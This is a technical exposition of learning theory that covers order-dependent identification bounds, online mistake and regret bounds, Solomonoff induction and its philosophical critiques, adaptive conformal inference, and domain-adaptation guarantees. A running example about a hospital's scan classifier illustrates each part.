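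A bound on training length applies to one order of training data, from short strings to long ones. Data could instead be ordered in other ways, such as proofs by difficulty or games by how far ahead a player must plan. Chenxiao Yang and colleagues ask whether any class of rules allows a bound that holds for every domain hierarchy, meaning every order in which finite labelled regions can arrive. The learner must again find the target rule exactly.

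The four learning goals differ in what the number of regions the learner needs is allowed to depend on. The table assumes yes-or-no labels and an infinite input space whose members can be numbered.

| Goal | The required number of regions may depend on | Classes that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | the target rule and the order | countable classes |
| A2 | the order only | finite classes |
| A3 | the target rule only | one rule, or two rules that agree on finitely many inputs |
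| A4 | neither | one rule, or two rules that agree on finitely many inputs |

The proof for A3 and A4 starts with any three different rules. There are only two possible labels, so on any input at least two of the three rules must agree. Every input therefore belongs to at least one of their agreement sets:

$$\{h_1 = h_2\} \cup \{h_1 = h_3\} \cup \{h_2 = h_3\} = \Omega,$$

where Ω is the whole input space. Three finite sets can't cover an infinite space, so some two of the rules agree on infinitely many inputs. An adversary can then choose an order that reveals as many of those inputs as they like before any others. Until the first other input arrives, the learner receives the same data under both rules, and it must be wrong about at least one of them.

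Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 upwards, and the learner knows that the target is one of three rules: accept even numbers, accept multiples of 4, or accept nothing. If the first million examples are all odd numbers, every label is "no" and all three rules still fit. The PAC guarantee would need only 82 examples for this class with both ε and δ at 5%. The difficulty comes entirely from the order of the examples, since the class has only three rules.

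This theorem doesn't contradict the bound for automata, because when strings are ordered by length, different small automata soon disagree on one. In any fixed order, the rules in a finite class can eventually be told apart. Chenxiao Yang and colleagues also consider infinite classes with only finitely many rules at each level of complexity. For any rate of growth, they construct an order in which the number of regions needed exceeds it at every high enough level of complexity. A bound for a transformer on long strings therefore gives no bound for the same transformer on difficult proofs or distant plans.

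Given a list of the rules in a countable class, one can also design a favourable order, in which the first m regions distinguish all of the first m rules. But designing it requires knowing where the rules differ, and for some classes no computer can work this out. If no program can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule, as with linear grammars, no order that a computer can generate has a computable bound.

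### Why straight lines escape the proof

The theorem does not cover straight lines, because their outputs can be any number. There are infinitely many lines, yet two noise-free measurements identify any one of them, in whatever order the measurements arrive. The proof requires two of the three rules to agree on each input, but three lines can give three different outputs for the same input. Two different lines cross at most once, so they agree on at most one input.

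Allowing more than two labels does not by itself avoid the problem. With k labels, at least two of any k + 1 rules must agree on a given input, so the same argument shows that some two of them agree on infinitely many inputs. The argument therefore applies to a classifier that sorts scans into ten categories, as it does to one with two, provided its class contains at least 11 rules.

Chenxiao Yang and colleagues give a version of the line example in which a learner sees only points on the target line, and two such points identify it. If the learner instead received yes-or-no labels for arbitrary points, an adversary could keep showing it points that lie on neither of two candidate lines, all labelled "no". A measured output is much more informative because it rules out every line that doesn't pass through the measured point.

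Real-valued outputs don't help if the rules can share a long stretch. Consider the functions

$$f_1(x) = x \quad \text{and} \quad f_2(x) = x + \max(0,\, x - 60).$$

A small ReLU network can represent both functions. They agree at every density up to 60 and differ above it, so measurements below 60 cannot distinguish them. A network limited to straight lines would exclude f₂, but that helps only if the scanner's response has no bend at 60.

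### Small errors and the support of the training data

Most users would accept a small error rate instead of exact identification, which makes the problem much easier if the order and the deployment distribution Q are both fixed. If a learner's rule fits all the labels revealed so far, its risk under Q is at most the probability of the inputs not yet revealed. That probability approaches zero as the regions grow, whatever the hypothesis class.

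But allowing errors doesn't give a bound that works for every order of inputs. Suppose two rules agree on infinitely many inputs, and Q gives probability Δ to the inputs on which they differ. If the inputs on which they agree come first, the learner returns the same rule h whichever of the two is the target. Wherever the two rules differ, h disagrees with at least one of them. Its risks under the two targets therefore add up to at least Δ, so one of them is at least Δ/2.

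In the whole-number example, let Q give probability 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 2, 1/8 to 3, and so on. The even numbers then have a total probability of 1/3. After any number of odd training examples, a learner has a risk of at least 1/6 on at least one of two targets, one that accepts even numbers and one that accepts nothing.

Chenxiao Yang and colleagues also return to random training examples, where the support of P is important. If P gives positive probability to every input and H is finite, one sample size works for every target rule in H and every deployment distribution. Any two rules in H differ on some input that P can produce, so a large enough sample will very probably contain a distinguishing example for each pair. When it does, the learner identifies the target rule exactly and has zero error under every Q.

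Suppose P produces a multiple of 4 once in a thousand draws, an even number that isn't a multiple of 4 equally often, and odd numbers the rest of the time. The probability of missing at least one kind of even number in m draws is at most 2 × 0.999^m, which falls below 5% at about 3,700 draws. After that many examples, the learner can very probably identify which of the three rules is the target. This guarantee needs no assumption about Q, but the sample size depends on how rarely P produces the examples that distinguish the rules.

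If the training distribution P leaves out some inputs, the guarantee can fail however many examples the learner sees. For any class of at least three rules on an infinite space, there is a training distribution with infinite support on which every learner fails for some target, as long as Q gives every input positive probability. Failing here means that, at every sample size, the learner's risk exceeds a fixed positive level at least half the time. In the example, a distribution on the odd numbers causes this failure, even though it can supply infinitely many different training inputs.

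An architecture limits which rules a learner considers, and the training data have to distinguish between those that remain. A network that can output only intervals excludes the rules with labels reversed above a density of 60, but the first hospital's scans still don't show where the upper cut-off is. If physiologists can show that it lies somewhere between 60 and 100, the engineers could ask for a labelled scan at 80, then one at 70 or 90 depending on the answer, halving the range each time. Five such scans would reduce the uncertainty from 40 units to 1.25, provided the true rule is an interval.

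## Guarantees for learners that keep receiving correct answers

Engineers who lack scans above a density of 60 can ask for a few labelled ones before they release the classifier. A hospital that later uses it could have a radiologist read every scan after the classifier labels it, so that the classifier always receives the correct answer and can keep learning. Some guarantees for such a learner need no assumption about which patients will arrive.

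In sequential prediction, or online learning, the learner receives an input in each round, predicts the output, and then receives the correct output. The inputs may come from any source, including an adversary who knows the learner's program, and they may change abruptly. There is no separate training period, and the guarantee limits the number of mistakes over the whole sequence.

### Mistake bounds

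Suppose the target rule belongs to a known finite class H. The learner can predict by majority vote among the rules that fit all the answers so far. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and the learner discards them. It never discards the target, so it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, whatever order the inputs arrive in.

If the upper cut-off is one of 4,000 values between 60 and 100, and everything else about the rule is known, the classifier makes at most 11 mistakes, however many scans it labels. Without feedback, a classifier that settled on 65 when the true cut-off was 80 would misclassify every scan between those values.

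Majority voting also works for the three whole-number rules from the previous section, which were to accept even numbers, accept multiples of 4, or accept nothing. An adversary could delay identification of the target indefinitely by showing only odd numbers, but the learner would make no mistakes on them because all three rules reject odd numbers. After a first mistake, only one rule still fits the answers received, so the learner never makes a second.

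For infinite classes, the number that matters is the Littlestone dimension, named after Nick Littlestone. Picture a tree of questions in which each node is an input and each of its two branches is a possible answer. H shatters the tree if every path from top to bottom matches some rule in H. The Littlestone dimension, Ldim(H), is the largest depth of a complete tree that H shatters. Littlestone proved in 1988 that

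$$\min_A \; \max_{f \in H,\ \text{order}} \; \text{mistakes}(A) = \mathrm{Ldim}(H).$$

The proof of the lower bound uses an adversary that walks down a shattered tree of depth d and always declares the learner's prediction wrong. Some rule in H fits all those answers, so the learner makes d mistakes. For the upper bound, the learner keeps track of the rules that fit every answer so far. Each possible answer to a new input would leave a subset of these rules. If the current set has dimension d, the two subsets cannot both have dimension d, because the current set would then shatter a tree of depth d + 1. The learner predicts the answer that would leave the subset with the larger dimension, so every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

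A class with finite VC dimension can still have no mistake bound. If the cut-off can be any real number between 60 and 100, the adversary can present a scan at 80, then one at 70 or 90, and keep halving the range while declaring every prediction wrong. Some cut-off always fits the answers, so the number of mistakes has no limit. The engineers used the same halving to locate the cut-off, but they could stop once they were close enough.

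Chenxiao Yang and colleagues use a simple infinite class to show how little we can infer from a mistake bound about when mistakes will happen. Each rule in the class labels exactly one input "yes" and all others "no". A learner that answers "no" until it sees the "yes" input makes at most one mistake, so the Littlestone dimension is 1. But that mistake can come on the second input or the ten-millionth. After any number of "no" labels, every rule whose "yes" input has not yet appeared still fits the data, so nobody can calculate from the bound whether the mistake is about to happen.

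### Competing with experts

Mistake bounds assume that H contains the target rule. Without that assumption, no learner can guarantee a useful limit on its total errors. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, notes that random guessing is right half the time on average, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. He therefore compares the learner with a set of N experts, which can be any prediction methods. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the expert with the lowest total loss after the last round.

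A learner whose answers are fully predictable can fail even by this comparison. Suppose one expert always answers "normal" and the other always answers "abnormal". An adversary can work out each of the learner's answers in advance and make every one wrong. Exactly one expert is right in each round, so the better one is wrong at most half the time.

The learner can avoid this by choosing an expert at random, provided the adversary fixes the correct answer before the draw. Each expert starts with weight 1. Whenever an expert errs, the learner multiplies that expert's weight by $e^{-\eta}$, where η is a small positive number. The learner follows each expert with probability proportional to the expert's current weight.

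To bound the regret, let L be the learner's expected number of errors over T rounds, $L_i$ the number of errors by expert i, and W the total weight at the end. W is at least the final weight of any one expert, $e^{-\eta L_i}$. It also shrinks whenever the learner is likely to be wrong. If the probability of an error in some round is m, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma shows that the total weight shrinks by a factor of at most $e^{-\eta m + \eta^2/8}$, that is, to no more than this fraction of its previous value. Putting the two facts together gives

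$$e^{-\eta L_i} \leq W \leq N e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L - L_i \leq \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which gives

$$L - \min_i L_i \leq \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

Suppose the hospital has 100 classifiers from different sources and uses them on 10,000 scans. Then η is about 0.06, so each error reduces a classifier's weight by about 6%. In expectation, the learner makes at most 152 more errors than the best classifier, or 1.5% of the scans. Hazan's slightly simpler proof gives a limit of 429. Neither limit depends on where the patients come from or on whether the target rule stays the same.

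However, the bound guarantees a low error rate only if at least one expert has a low error rate. If the best of the 100 classifiers misclassifies 40% of the scans, the learner may misclassify 41.5%. If all of them misclassify every scan, so does the learner, and its regret is zero. The hospital could add one expert that always answers "normal" and another that always answers "abnormal", but the learner's error rate could still be about 51.5%, slightly worse than a coin flip.

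The best single expert may also be a poor standard when conditions change. Suppose one classifier is perfect until a new disease arrives halfway through and no better than chance afterwards, and another does the reverse. Each is wrong on about 25% of the scans, so the bound only limits the learner's error rate to 26.5%. The engineers can lower this limit by adding every strategy that follows one classifier up to some round and another from then on. That makes about 99 million experts, but the permitted regret grows with the square root of ln N, so it only doubles, to about 303 errors. The best new expert makes no errors in this example, so the learner's error rate is at most about 3%.

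### Meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses regret bounds to respond to Hume. Hans Reichenbach had suggested that induction might succeed wherever any method could, even if nobody can show that it will work. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reports that Reichenbach's version, which relied on long-run frequencies, was ultimately not convincing. Schurz instead recommends meta-induction, which weights every available prediction method by its past success.

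His argument has two steps. The first is a mathematical result that in any possible world, however irregular, the average error of a suitable meta-inductive method will eventually be almost as low as that of the best available method. The second is the empirical observation that scientific induction has so far predicted much better than alternatives such as fortune-telling. A meta-inductivist therefore has reason to rely on scientific induction now. The argument seems to avoid Hume's circle because the first step does not assume that the future will resemble the past.

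The best available method may still be useless. Schurz can accept this objection because he claims only that meta-induction is optimal. Someone who has to predict anyway has a reason to choose a policy that cannot do much worse than any available alternative. This reasonably answers Hume's question about what to do, but it doesn't give the hospital an acceptable error rate.

Goodman's puzzle is a problem for the second step. Up to date t, the method that predicts green emeralds and the method that predicts grue ones have identical records. If they started with equal weights, they still have equal weights at t, so their past success gives no reason to prefer "green". A meta-inductivist can reply that the first emerald after t will show which method is right, with at most one error. This reply works if the colours are certain to follow one of the two rules and someone checks the emerald. It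 justifies a way to recover from the wrong choice, but it doesn't justify preferring either method beforehand.

Another difficulty is choosing which methods to include. For 10,000 yes-or-no questions there are 2^10,000 possible sequences of answers. If we count each as an expert, one of them makes no errors, but the regret bound is about 5,900 errors, more than random guessing would make on average. Schurz's restriction to available methods avoids this, since nobody can pick out the perfect sequence in advance. But someone must then decide which methods are available, and how to treat them if there are infinitely many.

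### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using every computer program to predict the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, which can encode almost any data. A program of ℓ bits gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes the method as prediction with an infinite class of experts, one for each computable environment.

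Suppose a program of 1,000 bits generates the sequence. The learner discards every program that has output a wrong bit and guesses the next bit by a weighted majority vote. When the guess is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that predicted the wrong bit, so the total weight at least halves. After M wrong guesses it is at most 2^−M. The true program always survives with its weight of 2^−1,000, so

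$$2^{-1000} \leq 2^{-M}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad M \leq 1000.$$

The learner makes at most about 1,000 wrong guesses, even if the sequence goes on forever. A similar bound covers programs that output probabilities. The usual measure there is log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the bit that occurred. Let $\mu_i(x)$ be the probability that predictor i gives to the whole sequence x. The weighted mixture of all predictors, ξ, gives x at least $w_i\mu_i(x)$, where $w_i$ is the starting weight of predictor i. Taking logarithms gives

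$$L(\xi, x) - L(\mu_i, x) = \log_2 \frac{\mu_i(x)}{\xi(x)} \leq \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}.$$

For a 1,000-bit predictor with weight 2^−1,000, the extra loss is at most 1,000 bits on every sequence. This limit does not grow with time, unlike the bound for a fixed number of experts.

We can read these results as limits on either wrong guesses or regret. The limit on wrong guesses requires an assumption about the target rule, that some program generates the correct answers. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that nature is not, to his knowledge, under the same computability restrictions as statisticians. The limit on regret assumes nothing about nature, but it compares the learner only with computable rivals, so the learner may predict badly if they all do.

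Neither bound limits when the errors occur. For example, a lamp could alternate between on and off until a hidden counter keeps it on. To delay that change by 3 billion seconds, or about 95 years, the lamp's program only has to contain that number, which takes 63 bits in one simple code. The learner could predict perfectly for most of a century and then start making mistakes without exceeding either bound.

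Some short programs cause much longer delays. A program can print 0s while it runs another computation and switch to 1s if that computation finishes. A learner that expects 0s will be wrong at the switch. If we could calculate from a program's length the latest time such a switch could happen, we could tell which computations ever finish by waiting until then. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell this in general, so no computable function of a program's length limits how late the last mistake can come.

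### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If an interpreter of c bits translates one language into another, the shortest programs in the two differ by at most c bits, and the mistake bounds differ by at most c mistakes. An interpreter of 50,000 bits could therefore raise the limit from 1,000 mistakes to 51,000, although mathematicians often treat such constants as negligible.

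Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates this with a learner that has seen ten 0s. In Python, printing 0 forever takes a shorter program than printing ten 0s and then 1s. But on some universal machines, called "gruesome", the second sequence has the shorter program, and a learner based on one of them may predict a 1. This is Goodman's puzzle with a choice of machine in place of a choice of vocabulary. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, called identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest.

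Defenders of the method reply that learners based on different machines converge as data accumulate. Sterkenburg points out that they do so with probability one under suitable distributions, but not on every sequence. For any two of these learners, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Long-run convergence also doesn't guarantee that the learners agree on the eleventh bit.

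### The information vantage point

Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland offer another reply in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They favour programs that are short relative to a given body of information and the computer that reads it, rather than seeking an absolute measure of simplicity. They call the information and computer together an information vantage point. For an AI system connected to the internet, it might include a snapshot of the whole web.

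For example, someone with no other resources needs the whole text of *Hamlet* to specify the play, but someone with a web connection can specify it with a short program that downloads the text. Likewise, a state-of-the-art predictor may take millions of lines of code to write from scratch but only one line to download.

Let q be the available information and $M^q$ the Solomonoff predictor whose programs can consult q. Let $\mu_p$ be any rival predictor, with code p. Theorem 3 of the paper states that for every sequence x,

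$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \leq I^q(p:x) + c, \qquad \text{where} \qquad I^q(p:x) = \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}.$$

Here $M^{p,q}$ is the Solomonoff predictor with access to both p and q, and c depends only on the universal computer. The quantity $I^q(p:x)$ measures how much access to p would reduce the predictor's loss on x. The paper interprets it as the information about x that is in p but not in q.

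The main step of the proof uses the fact that a universal predictor that can read $p$ can also run it, so $M^{p,q}$ loses at most a constant more than $\mu_p$. The regret of $M^q$ against $M^{p,q}$ is exactly $I^q(p:x)$, so its regret against $\mu_p$ is at most $I^q(p:x)$ plus a constant. The regret against $\mu_p$ can be much smaller than this bound, because $M^{p,q}$ can use information in $q$ that $p$ lacks.

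Suppose a rival classifier's code contains the correct labels for the hospital's next 1,000 scans. It will make no errors, and $M^q$ may do much worse, but the rival's code contains up to 1,000 bits of information about those labels. By contrast, a randomised algorithm may use an endless string of random bits. A bound based on the length of its code would be infinite, but the random bits contain almost no information about the scans, so Theorem 3 still gives a small regret bound. The paper also proves that no small program can create information about x, even with random numbers, so engineers cannot give a learner more information about the scans than they already have.

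The theorem is partly true by definition, because it measures information by how much it improves the Solomonoff predictor. Its substantive claims are that a universal predictor loses little by running a rival's code, and that computation alone cannot produce the missing information. Ebtekar and colleagues present their preference for accessible programs as a response to the meta-no-free-lunch corollary, and acknowledge that $M^q$ may not predict accurately. If nothing on the web is relevant to a new disease, the theorem guarantees only that no predictor built from the same information would do much better.

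It also leaves some dependence on the language. The paper argues that if we have access to a better computer, its description will already be in q. But someone still has to choose the machine that reads q. A gruesome machine could read the same snapshot of the web and still predict 1s after ten 0s. Theorem 3 would apply to it too, with a constant large enough to allow for the mistakes.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

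No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, because it would have to determine which programs will never produce another bit. In 1963 Hilary Putnam published a more general argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's formulation, a universal method should be computable and should eventually predict every computable sequence correctly. Putnam proved that no method meets both conditions.

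For any computable predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that defeats it. At each step, the construction computes the probabilities the predictor gives to 0 and 1, and chooses a bit whose probability is at most 1/2. The sequence is still computable because the predictor is. Its program is only slightly longer than the predictor's, since it only needs to run the predictor and print the chosen bit.

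If the engineers add that program to their pool of experts, the new combined predictor is still computable, so another sequence defeats it. Putnam concluded that there is no cleverest learning machine, since for every machine some other can learn all the same patterns and more.

Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's idea rigorous around 1970, avoided part of the problem by using a weaker kind of computability. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight whenever it produces the observed bits. The total for a given sequence only rises and approaches the correct value, though no one can tell how close it is. But a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as the computation continues. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, similar to Putnam's, that no computation can approach these predictions steadily from below.

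To make a prediction, the hospital has to stop the computation at some point. Sterkenburg argues that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies. If the rule is not computable, nobody can use it. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

Neth combines this with the problem of language, arguing that computable approximations of Solomonoff predictors do not always converge. Defenders usually respond to gruesome machines by saying that the predictors converge, and to incomputability by saying that we can approximate them. If Neth is right, they must either accept that the choice of language may matter permanently or recommend a method that no person or machine can use.

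Sterkenburg also doubts that the method supports Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The same predictors have other mathematical descriptions that don't involve program length, and their reliability comes from giving some weight to every computable possibility. Program lengths determine how many mistakes the bound allows on a particular sequence, but any positive weights that add up to at most 1 would give a bound of the same form.

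### How often learners succeed

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) compares the sequences on which a learning method succeeds with those on which it fails. The learner predicts a sequence one bit at a time, sees the correct bit after each prediction, and may use any method, computable or not. In the simplest case, success means making no mistakes after some point. Each method then succeeds on a countable set of sequences and fails on an uncountable one. After the last mistake, every bit matches the method's prediction, so the bits up to that mistake determine the rest of the sequence, and there are only countably many finite strings of bits.

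Belot also considers learners whose mistakes may continue forever but become so infrequent that their share of all predictions approaches zero. A method can then succeed on uncountably many sequences, but these are still rare in the sense that they form what topologists call a meagre set. A set of sequences is meagre if, when two players take turns extending a string of bits, the second player can always keep the resulting infinite sequence out of the set. Here, the second player adds bits on each turn that contradict the method's predictions, until more than half of all its predictions so far have been wrong. The share of mistakes then never settles near zero, whatever the first player does.

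No method is best either, because for any method that predicts bits, the method that always predicts the opposite succeeds on a completely different set of sequences. These results are compatible with regret bounds, since a learner can have low regret on a sequence where it and all its experts fail.

Belot's theorems don't depend on a uniform distribution, or on any probabilities, so they avoid the main criticism of Wolpert's average. But for the same reason, they don't show that failure is probable. There are only countably many computable sequences, but Solomonoff's method eventually predicts every one of them, so the number of uncomputable sequences doesn't matter if the world produces only computable ones.

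### Adaptive conformal inference

Hospitals may prefer reliable uncertainty estimates to low regret. Conformal methods output a set of labels that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The standard versions assume that new cases are statistically similar to earlier ones. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which uses feedback to avoid that assumption.

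The method has a setting $a_t$ that determines how large the set is in round t. At 0 or below, the set contains every label, and at 1 or above it is empty. Let α be the desired rate of misses, and let $e_t$ be 1 if the set misses the correct label and 0 otherwise. After each round,

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

where γ is a small positive step size. A miss makes later sets larger, and a hit makes them slightly smaller. The setting can never go below −γ or above 1 + γ, because a set with every label cannot miss and an empty set always does. Adding up the changes over T rounds gives

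$$\left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha \right| = \frac{|a_1 - a_{T+1}|}{\gamma T} \leq \frac{\max(a_1, 1 - a_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

If α and $a_1$ are both 0.1, the step size is 0.005 and there are 10,000 scans, the right-hand side is about 0.018. The share of misses is therefore between 8.2% and 11.8%, whichever patients arrive and however bad the classifier is. After 1,000 scans, the bound guarantees only that the share is at most about 28%.

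A bound that holds however bad the classifier is cannot show that its sets are useful. A system could output both labels, "normal" and "abnormal", for nine scans out of ten and an empty set for the tenth. It would have exactly 90% coverage without looking at a single scan. The hospital also needs to know how often the sets contain just one label. (A set that contains both is a form of abstention, for which there are separate guarantees.)

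The rate is also guaranteed only as an average over time, not for each kind of patient. If 10% of the scans show damage from a new disease, the sets could miss the correct label on all of those scans and no others, and the long-run coverage would still be 90%.

### Irreversible errors and missing feedback

All these guarantees allow some errors, so they are useful only if the hospital can tolerate those errors and learn from them. The learner that answers "no" until it sees the one positive case makes at most one mistake, and it meets that bound even if the mistake kills a patient.

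Regret bounds can weight errors by severity, but they need an upper limit on the loss in a single round. Hazan explains that without one, an adversary could keep shrinking the losses after the first round, so that the learner never recovers from its initial loss. If the worst error counts as much as 1,000 ordinary ones, the limit of 152 extra errors becomes 152,000 ordinary errors, which would permit 152 errors of the worst kind.

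The comparison with experts also assumes that every expert would have faced the same cases. If an error closes the hospital or changes which patients come to it, an expert that avoided the error would have faced different cases afterwards, and standard regret does not count that difference.

If the radiologist stops checking scans, the bounds no longer apply. The hospital can keep using the current rule, but it needs some reason to think that later cases will be like earlier ones. Suppose, for example, that all cases are independent draws from one distribution and a learner makes at most M mistakes in T rounds. If the hospital picks at random one of the T rules the learner used, the expected risk of that rule is at most M/T. This is a good guarantee when T is large, but it brings back the i.i.d. assumption.

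Feedback may also depend on the prediction. A hospital might order a biopsy only when the classifier labels a scan abnormal, and so never find out about cancers in the scans labelled normal. The learner that answers "no" until corrected would then receive no corrections, and could repeat its one mistake on every scan of the same kind.

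## Assumptions that link training data to deployment

A hospital that gets no corrections after installing the classifier has to rely on what the engineers learned from other patients' scans. Those scans are informative about its own patients only if the two groups are related somehow, and most guarantees for a deployment distribution Q state that relation as an assumption. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) ask for assumptions that an expert in the field can judge, that are mathematically precise and that are strong enough to imply a guarantee. Their impression was that very few assumptions in use met these requirements.

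### A bounded density ratio

Suppose the target rule f is the same at both hospitals, and no kind of scan is more than B times as common under Q as under P. Write p(x) and q(x) for the two probabilities of a scan x. Then

$$R_Q(h) = \sum_{x:\,h(x)\neq f(x)} q(x) \;\leq\; B\sum_{x:\,h(x)\neq f(x)} p(x) = B\,R_P(h).$$

If B = 20, a classifier with 1% error at the first hospital therefore has at most 20% error at the later one. Its error can reach that limit. For example, if scans of patients over 90 make up 2% of the first hospital's total and 40% of the later hospital's, and the classifier gets half of those scans wrong and no others, its error rises from 1% to 20%.

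If B = 20, the engineers need an error below 0.25% under P to keep it below 5% under Q. For a million candidate rules, this raises the number of scans required by the PAC guarantee from 337 to 6,725.

If the engineers know the ratio q(x)/p(x) for every scan, they can also estimate the later hospital's error from the first hospital's labelled scans. They add up q(x)/p(x) over the scans the model gets wrong and divide by the total number of scans, n. The standard deviation of this estimate is at most $\sqrt{B\,R_Q(h)/n}$. For B = 20, a true error of 5% and 10,000 scans, this bound is one percentage point. As B grows, a few heavily weighted scans dominate the estimate, which is why Ben-David and colleagues warn that weighting methods need very large samples.

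When Q leaves the support of P, no finite B exists. The engineers can still set aside the region T where the ratio exceeds B, which gives

$$R_Q(h) \leq B\,R_P(h) + Q(T).$$

If 10% of the later scans show damage from a new disease, and the ratio for the others is at most 20, the bound rises from 20% to 30%. But if every later patient has a density between 65 and 80, where the first hospital had no scans, Q(T) is 100% and the bound is useless. A classifier that may abstain can do better with such patients, but one that must always answer needs more information about f.

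The engineers can partly check the ratio before deployment if the later hospital sends unlabelled scans. They can compare how often each age group or scanner type appears, though a rare subtype within a group may have a much higher ratio than the group as a whole. A sample of 1,000 scans has about a 37% chance of missing a kind of scan that makes up one in a thousand. Any kind missing from the sample probably makes up less than 0.3% of the scans, so overlooking it adds little to the average error, though it may still matter for the patients affected.

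Nobody can check from unlabelled scans whether f stays the same, and even labelled scans may not be enough. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when the input space is far larger than the training and deployment samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both. Any labels in the two samples are then consistent with covariate shift, because no input has received two different labels.

### The domain-adaptation bound

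Two hospitals' scans may never match pixel for pixel, but that need not matter to the rules in a hypothesis class H. If H contains only intervals of tissue density, it makes no difference that the second hospital's images have a different border. Shai Ben-David and other collaborators used this idea in a bound from 2006. Let the disagreement region of two rules be the set of inputs on which they give different outputs, which is everything outside their agreement set. Define

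$$d_H(P,Q) = \max_{h,h' \in H} \big|P(h \neq h') - Q(h \neq h')\big|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h \in H}\big[R_P(h) + R_Q(h)\big].$$

(For infinite classes the maximum and minimum may only be limits.) Then every rule h in H satisfies

$$R_Q(h) \leq R_P(h) + d_H(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The proof uses the rule h* that achieves the minimum in λ. Whenever h gets a later scan wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus the probability of disagreement under Q. Switching from Q to P changes that probability by at most d_H. Under P, the two rules can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which has probability at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

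If the classifier's training-distribution error R_P is 2%, d_H is 6% and λ is 3%, the later hospital's error is at most 11%. The engineers can estimate R_P from labelled scans that they held back at the first hospital.

The engineers can estimate d_H from unlabelled scans from both hospitals. If the rules are single cut-offs on a density scale, the disagreement regions are the stretches between two cut-offs, so they look for the stretch whose share of scans differs most between the hospitals. The number of scans they need depends on the VC dimension, not on P or Q. For the patients with densities between 65 and 80, d_H is 100%, so the engineers would at least learn that the bound doesn't help.

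The remaining term, λ, is small if one rule in H does well at both hospitals. It is zero if f belongs to H and applies at both. Estimating λ requires labels from the later hospital, so without them any value given to λ rests on an assumption about the target rule.

Training a network to extract features whose distribution is the same at both hospitals makes d_H small and so apparently improves the bound, but Arjovsky shows that it can also remove information the classifier needs. At the referral clinic, 40% of scans are abnormal, against 5% at the first hospital. If the features have the same distribution at both, any classifier that uses them will call the same share of scans abnormal at both. If that share is 5%, the classifier must be wrong on at least 35% of the clinic's scans. Whatever the share, its error rates at the two sites add up to at least 35%. The network has therefore reduced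 d_H to zero but raised λ to at least 35%, and the engineers can see only the change in d_H. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) describes this neglect of label shift as a general weakness of methods based on invariant features.

The theory has also been a poor guide to measured performance. Its upper bound on error can be true and still be far above the actual error. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2022) compared the theory with the results of many ordinarily trained networks on three popular datasets and found that it did not tightly explain how well the networks did on new kinds of data.

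### Why covariate shift is not enough

Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that no learner can, in general, use the unlabelled scans to avoid either of these terms. If the learner has no labels from Q, covariate shift and a small d_H do not guarantee success, and neither do covariate shift and a small λ.

As an example of a small d_H, suppose the first hospital's scanner records only odd densities from 1 to 99, and the later hospital's records only even densities from 2 to 100. Each scanner records its 50 values equally often. H contains the rules that label every density below a single cut-off normal and every density above it abnormal. In any stretch of the scale, the two hospitals' shares of scans differ by at most one value in 50, so d_H is 2%. All the first hospital's scans are normal.

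The target rule might label every scan normal, or it might label odd densities normal and even densities abnormal. The learner receives the same data in both cases: odd densities labelled "normal" and even densities without labels. Whatever rule it returns will mislabel each later scan under exactly one of the two target rules, so its error rates under them add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because each target rule applies at both hospitals. But under the second rule λ is 98%, because no single cut-off does well at both hospitals.

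The covariate shift assumption allows a target rule that depends on whether a density is odd, even though no radiologist would take such a rule seriously. Assuming a small λ excludes it, because a small λ means that one simple rule works at both hospitals.

A small λ isn't enough either. The interval classifier trained only on densities below 60 can misclassify every later patient, even though λ is zero. λ is zero here because the target rule is an interval that applies at both hospitals. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a small λ is also insufficient for many other classes, including commonly used linear classifiers.

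The covariate shift assumption does not guarantee generalisation even if Q stays inside the support of P. Ben-David and colleagues note that giving the missing inputs a tiny probability under P would not change the outcome. For any fixed sample size, that probability can be small enough that the training sample almost certainly contains none of them. A bound on the density ratio excludes this case, because it limits how rare an input can be in training if it is common in deployment.

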